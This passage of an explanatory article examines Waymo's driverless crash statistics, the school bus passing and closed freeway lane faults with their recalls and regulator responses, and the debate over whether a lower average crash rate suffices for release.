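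The human drivers in the benchmark include drunk and distracted ones, often in old cars, which makes the benchmark easier to beat. Waymo cites an insurance study of 25 million of its driverless miles that addresses the age of the cars. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars overall, and 90% fewer than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021.

The benchmark leaves out freeways, where Waymo says it still has too few miles for a comparison. The 95% figure therefore applies only to city streets.

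### What is known about deaths

Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately, because it has not driven far enough to detect a statistically significant difference. At the national rate, 271.3 million miles would involve about three deaths, though that rate includes freeways and rural roads.

The three crashes in the table's first row include any confirmed fatal ones. Humanoid Liability, a website that tracks incidents involving robots, describes a crash in San Francisco in January 2025 in which a 27-year-old man died after a Tesla travelling at about 95 miles an hour hit several vehicles waiting at a junction, including an empty Waymo. The Waymo had stopped at a red light, so the crash is not evidence against its driving policy, but it must be included in a count that ignores fault. Counting that death, Waymo is well short of the roughly 435 million miles it would need under Kalra and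 Paddock's method.

Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes involving human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its own software in their place. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence that the cars would avoid many deaths caused by speeding or inattention. But a simulation built from human crashes contains only the mistakes that humans make, so it can't reveal a fatal error that only the software would make.

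### Peer review and outside checks

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed study by Waymo, applied the same approach to the first 56.7 million miles. It found significantly fewer crashes for all three main outcomes. The largest reduction was at junctions, where the rate of injury crashes between vehicles was 96% lower than with human drivers (interval 87% to 99%). None of the 11 crash types was significantly more common than with human drivers, but a real increase in a rare type might not reach significance over that distance.

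The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund, independently checked Waymo's crash record. Its researchers read the crash reports and kept those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles. This reduction is smaller than the one Waymo reports, but it covers minor crashes as well as those that cause injuries. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag, and many involved serious mistakes by other drivers.

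Critics mostly accept these figures but question how widely they apply. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts are concerned because the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance, and because catastrophic crashes are rare. Waymo also pools the miles driven by all its software releases. It defends this as normal in road safety research, since splitting the data would leave too few crashes to analyse. However, in autumn 2025 the newest release had a fault that earlier ones did not.

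### Cars that drove past school buses

In the United States, drivers must generally stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm, a hinged stop sign on its side. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for such a bus, then drove on before the arm retracted. Waymo explains the incident in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

The software had long included features to keep cars from obstructing priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. A release dated 20 August, which reached much of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking that bus or another priority vehicle. The car then moved off to clear the way, while children might still have been crossing. According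 to Waymo, the yielding features had not caused this behaviour before the release.

Police and school authorities issued 12 citations that Waymo linked to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November. The fleet was driving about two million miles a week when NHTSA opened an investigation in October, so it received roughly one citation per 1.2 million miles. A road test of 100,000 miles under the same conditions would have had about an 8% chance of including one, although the whole fleet received nearly two a week. Even without the full list, NHTSA's investigators inferred from the weekly mileage that the incident they had seen on video probably wasn't the only one.

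Waymo's engineers identified the behaviour in October. Between 5 and 17 November, the company installed new software that no longer prioritised clearing the way over staying stopped for a school bus. On 10 December, it filed a recall for 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the update. The recall report lists no collisions.

The Austin school district had meanwhile documented 19 illegal passes and asked Waymo to stop driving when children were travelling to and from school. On 24 November, NHTSA's Tanya Topka emailed Waymo to ask whether it had done so or planned to (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). Axios reported in *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) that Waymo declined to suspend service because it believed its fixes were sufficient.

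### Incidents after the fix

The incidents continued, and the Austin district had counted 24 by mid-January 2026, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but cannot order recalls, gives a preliminary account of one of the January incidents in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January, an empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a bus on an Austin road with two through lanes in each direction. It prompted a remote assistant, a person in Michigan who could advise the car, to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus illegally.

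The outcome was the same as in the autumn, but the cause was different. The car had stopped correctly, the software had low confidence in what it had detected, and a person gave the wrong answer. Correcting the priority between yielding and waiting could not have prevented this.

Another Waymo passed an Austin school bus illegally on 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus*. On 6 November, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 vehicles to examine whether a completed recall had solved the problem. Most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report.

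This finding shows that the problem persisted, but it doesn't show that the fix had no effect. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months, but almost a year passed between the fix and the query. If there had been 20 incidents in the first two months and 30 in the next ten, 60% would have come after the fix even though the monthly rate had fallen from ten to three. NHTSA keeps its total confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), so outsiders can't calculate the real rates.

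Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" and had "received no citations since March". That would be an improvement, though the number of citations depends on how many violations are detected. Austin's buses have cameras that record illegal passes, but reports from Atlanta, where schools recorded six such passes, depend on someone noticing the car.

### Closed freeway lanes

A similar sequence followed on freeways in 2026. In April and May, Waymo cars in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area drove past signs for closed ramps and into construction zones. Waymo temporarily restricted freeway driving and recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles in June, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*.

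Eight more closed-lane incidents occurred between 1 October and 6 November. On 9 November, three cars entered an active construction zone, and the next day another drove onto the shoulder to get round police who were slowing traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling the repeated incursions "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo stopped freeway trips nationwide.

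Waymo filed two more recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). One concerned the closed lanes, and the other cars that failed to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. Waymo's remedy for the closed lanes, for now, is to keep the cars off freeways, which narrows the operational design domain instead of correcting the driving policy.

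Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the closed-lane incidents. The benchmark leaves out freeways, so it would have had no comparable crashes even if one of these incidents had led to a serious crash.

It is hard to tell whether other developers' fleets combine a low crash rate with a recurring failure, because calculating a crash rate requires mileage as well as a list of incidents. The IIHS researchers identified 50 crashes involving Cruise vehicles and 10 involving Zoox vehicles that people would probably have reported to the police, but they could calculate a rate only for Waymo, the one company whose mileage was available. The evidence for the combination therefore comes only from Waymo, which is also the most open company.

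### What the failures say about training on averages

The school bus case shows that a fleet can have a very good average while repeating a specific, dangerous error. None of the known incidents caused a collision, so the error did not affect the crash statistics. If one of them had seriously injured a child, Waymo would have had four serious crashes instead of three, and the reduction would have been 93% instead of 95%. With ten such crashes, it would still have been 78%.

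This weakens Waymo's argument that its cars' crash rates would not be so low if they could not handle the difficult situations people meet over a lifetime of driving. That inference is fair for situations where a mistake usually causes a crash, but it doesn't hold for passing a school bus, which is nearly always harmless but occasionally fatal.

The case does not show that maximising expected reward caused the failure. The recall report describes an interaction between new predictions and existing yielding features, but it doesn't state whether either part was learned or how it was trained. Two hand-written rules, one for clearing the way and one for school buses, could create the same conflict if engineers gave the wrong one priority. The report also doesn't explain why the separate onboard layer, which Waymo says checks each path against traffic laws, did not stop the cars.

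Phil Koopman, who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, suspects that learning may have contributed to Waymo's school bus incidents. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, he writes that he would expect an end-to-end system to struggle with a comparatively rare situation that has its own driving rules. For example, a stop sign on a bus means something different from one on a post. But he stresses that this may not be the root cause, and Waymo says its system is not a pure end-to-end network.

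Koopman's point about mileage has stronger support. Before he knew the investigation's outcome, he argued that if the behaviour was new in the autumn of 2025, it would undermine safety claims based on the many miles driven before then. According to Waymo, the behaviour was new. NHTSA noted that the fleet had passed 100 million miles in July 2025, a month before the release that introduced the fault.

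School buses are also a familiar hazard, which Waymo's developers had already written features to handle. A test in which the car waits behind a bus until the stop arm retracts might have caught the error if the simulated traffic had also triggered the new prediction that the car was in the way.

### Whether a better average is enough for release

These incidents have intensified a dispute over what a driverless fleet must achieve before it may operate. Some hold that it only needs to cause less harm overall than human drivers. Others hold that, even if it does, the operator must also rule out certain patterns of behaviour and risks that fall too heavily on one group.

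#### The case for judging by the average

The argument for judging driverless cars by their average safety is that releasing them sooner could save lives. Waymo cites a RAND study that modelled the release of automated cars under different assumptions and found that releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. If cars with a 10% lower death rate took over a tenth of US driving, they would save about 370 people a year at the 2025 death toll, so waiting ten years for a better car would mean about 3,700 more deaths.

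Waymo's measured advantage is far larger than 10%. In an earlier update to its safety figures, when its cars were driving over four million miles a week, Waymo estimated that they prevented a crash with serious injuries about every eight days. NetChoice, a trade association for technology companies, uses the same record to argue for driverless cars. Both organisations have a commercial interest in the conclusion, but that doesn't change the calculation.

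A reader who commented on Koopman's article asked whether it is worth accepting automated cars that are much safer overall but worse in a few rare situations, if many fewer people die as a result. The reader added that human drivers commit violations every day, and the five who passed the bus in Austin are an example. Taking Waymo's cars off the road at school times would put some passengers into human-driven cars, which have over five times as many injury crashes per mile as Waymo's.

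#### The case for excluding patterns

Koopman replies that a company should not keep operating in the same way after its cars have repeatedly broken a law that protects children. A person who passed stopped school buses dozens of times would probably have lost their licence. He proposes a penalty-point system for automated drivers. After repeated dangerous behaviour, a company would have to stop operating or avoid the conditions in which the behaviour occurred.

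The comparison with a licence depends on whether a fleet counts as one driver. Two dozen violations in a school year would be extraordinary for one person, but Waymo's were spread over thousands of cars and millions of miles. The rate per mile or per encounter is therefore a fairer measure of risk. But it makes more sense to treat the fleet as one driver when deciding whether to intervene, because cars with the same faulty software will repeat a mistake until someone changes the software, whereas thousands of people who each illegally pass a school bus once have made separate mistakes.

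Even the rate is disputed. Waymo has maintained that its cars were better than human drivers around school buses, while Koopman roughly calculates that they were "perhaps 10x worse". A survey of US school transport officials, cited by School Bus Fleet, estimated about 39.3 million illegal passes in 2025. Americans drive roughly 3.3 trillion miles a year, so that is about 12 passes per million miles, compared with fewer than one citation per million for Waymo during the faulty release. But the survey estimates all illegal passes, most of which never lead to a citation. A fair comparison would count how often human drivers and Waymo's cars each meet a stopped school bus, and in what share of those encounters they illegally pass it.

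Uneven risk is a separate objection that would apply even if total harm fell. In a hypothetical city, human drivers seriously injure 100 people a year, including one child at a school bus. A driverless fleet that seriously injured 20 people a year, including five such children, would reduce serious injuries by 80% but make school bus stops five times as dangerous for children. Those children would face a higher risk so that other people could be safer, and they could neither agree to it nor avoid it.

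Waymo's published figures don't show such a shift for any large group. Crashes that injured pedestrians fell by 93%, cyclists by 86% and motorcyclists by 82%. Front-to-rear collisions fell by much less, but they still fell. However, the figures don't separate out children, or children boarding a bus. In January 2026, a Waymo struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, which led to another federal investigation, but one collision isn't enough to estimate a rate.

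#### How far apart the two sides are

Waymo does not claim that a good average is enough. It bases the decision to release software on a safety case that must show an "absence of unreasonable risk", and describes the crash comparison as a check after release. Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025) reports that when Waymo announced the school bus recall, it cited its low rate of pedestrian injuries but also acknowledged that high standards require it to recognise shortcomings in its cars' behaviour. The company therefore accepts in principle that a pattern of failures can be unacceptable, but it disagreed with the Austin district about what to do while the pattern continued.

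The RAND argument barely applies to that question, because it compares early release with years of delay. Koopman suggested much narrower measures. Waymo could have kept its cars off the road while school buses were running, put safety drivers back in the cars, or used bus-tracking apps to avoid the buses. Each measure would have kept most of the service and most of its safety benefit.

Those who judge fleets by their average crash rate can answer that every such restriction has drawbacks, and that a large enough fleet will always show some embarrassing pattern of failure. A regulator that suspended service for each one would eventually lose more safety than it gained, so there is good reason to weigh how dangerous the pattern is against how much driving the restriction removes. California made this kind of judgement about the closed lanes. It acted although Waymo had reported no injuries,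 and it barred the cars from freeways but not from city streets, the source of nearly all the evidence for their lower crash rate.
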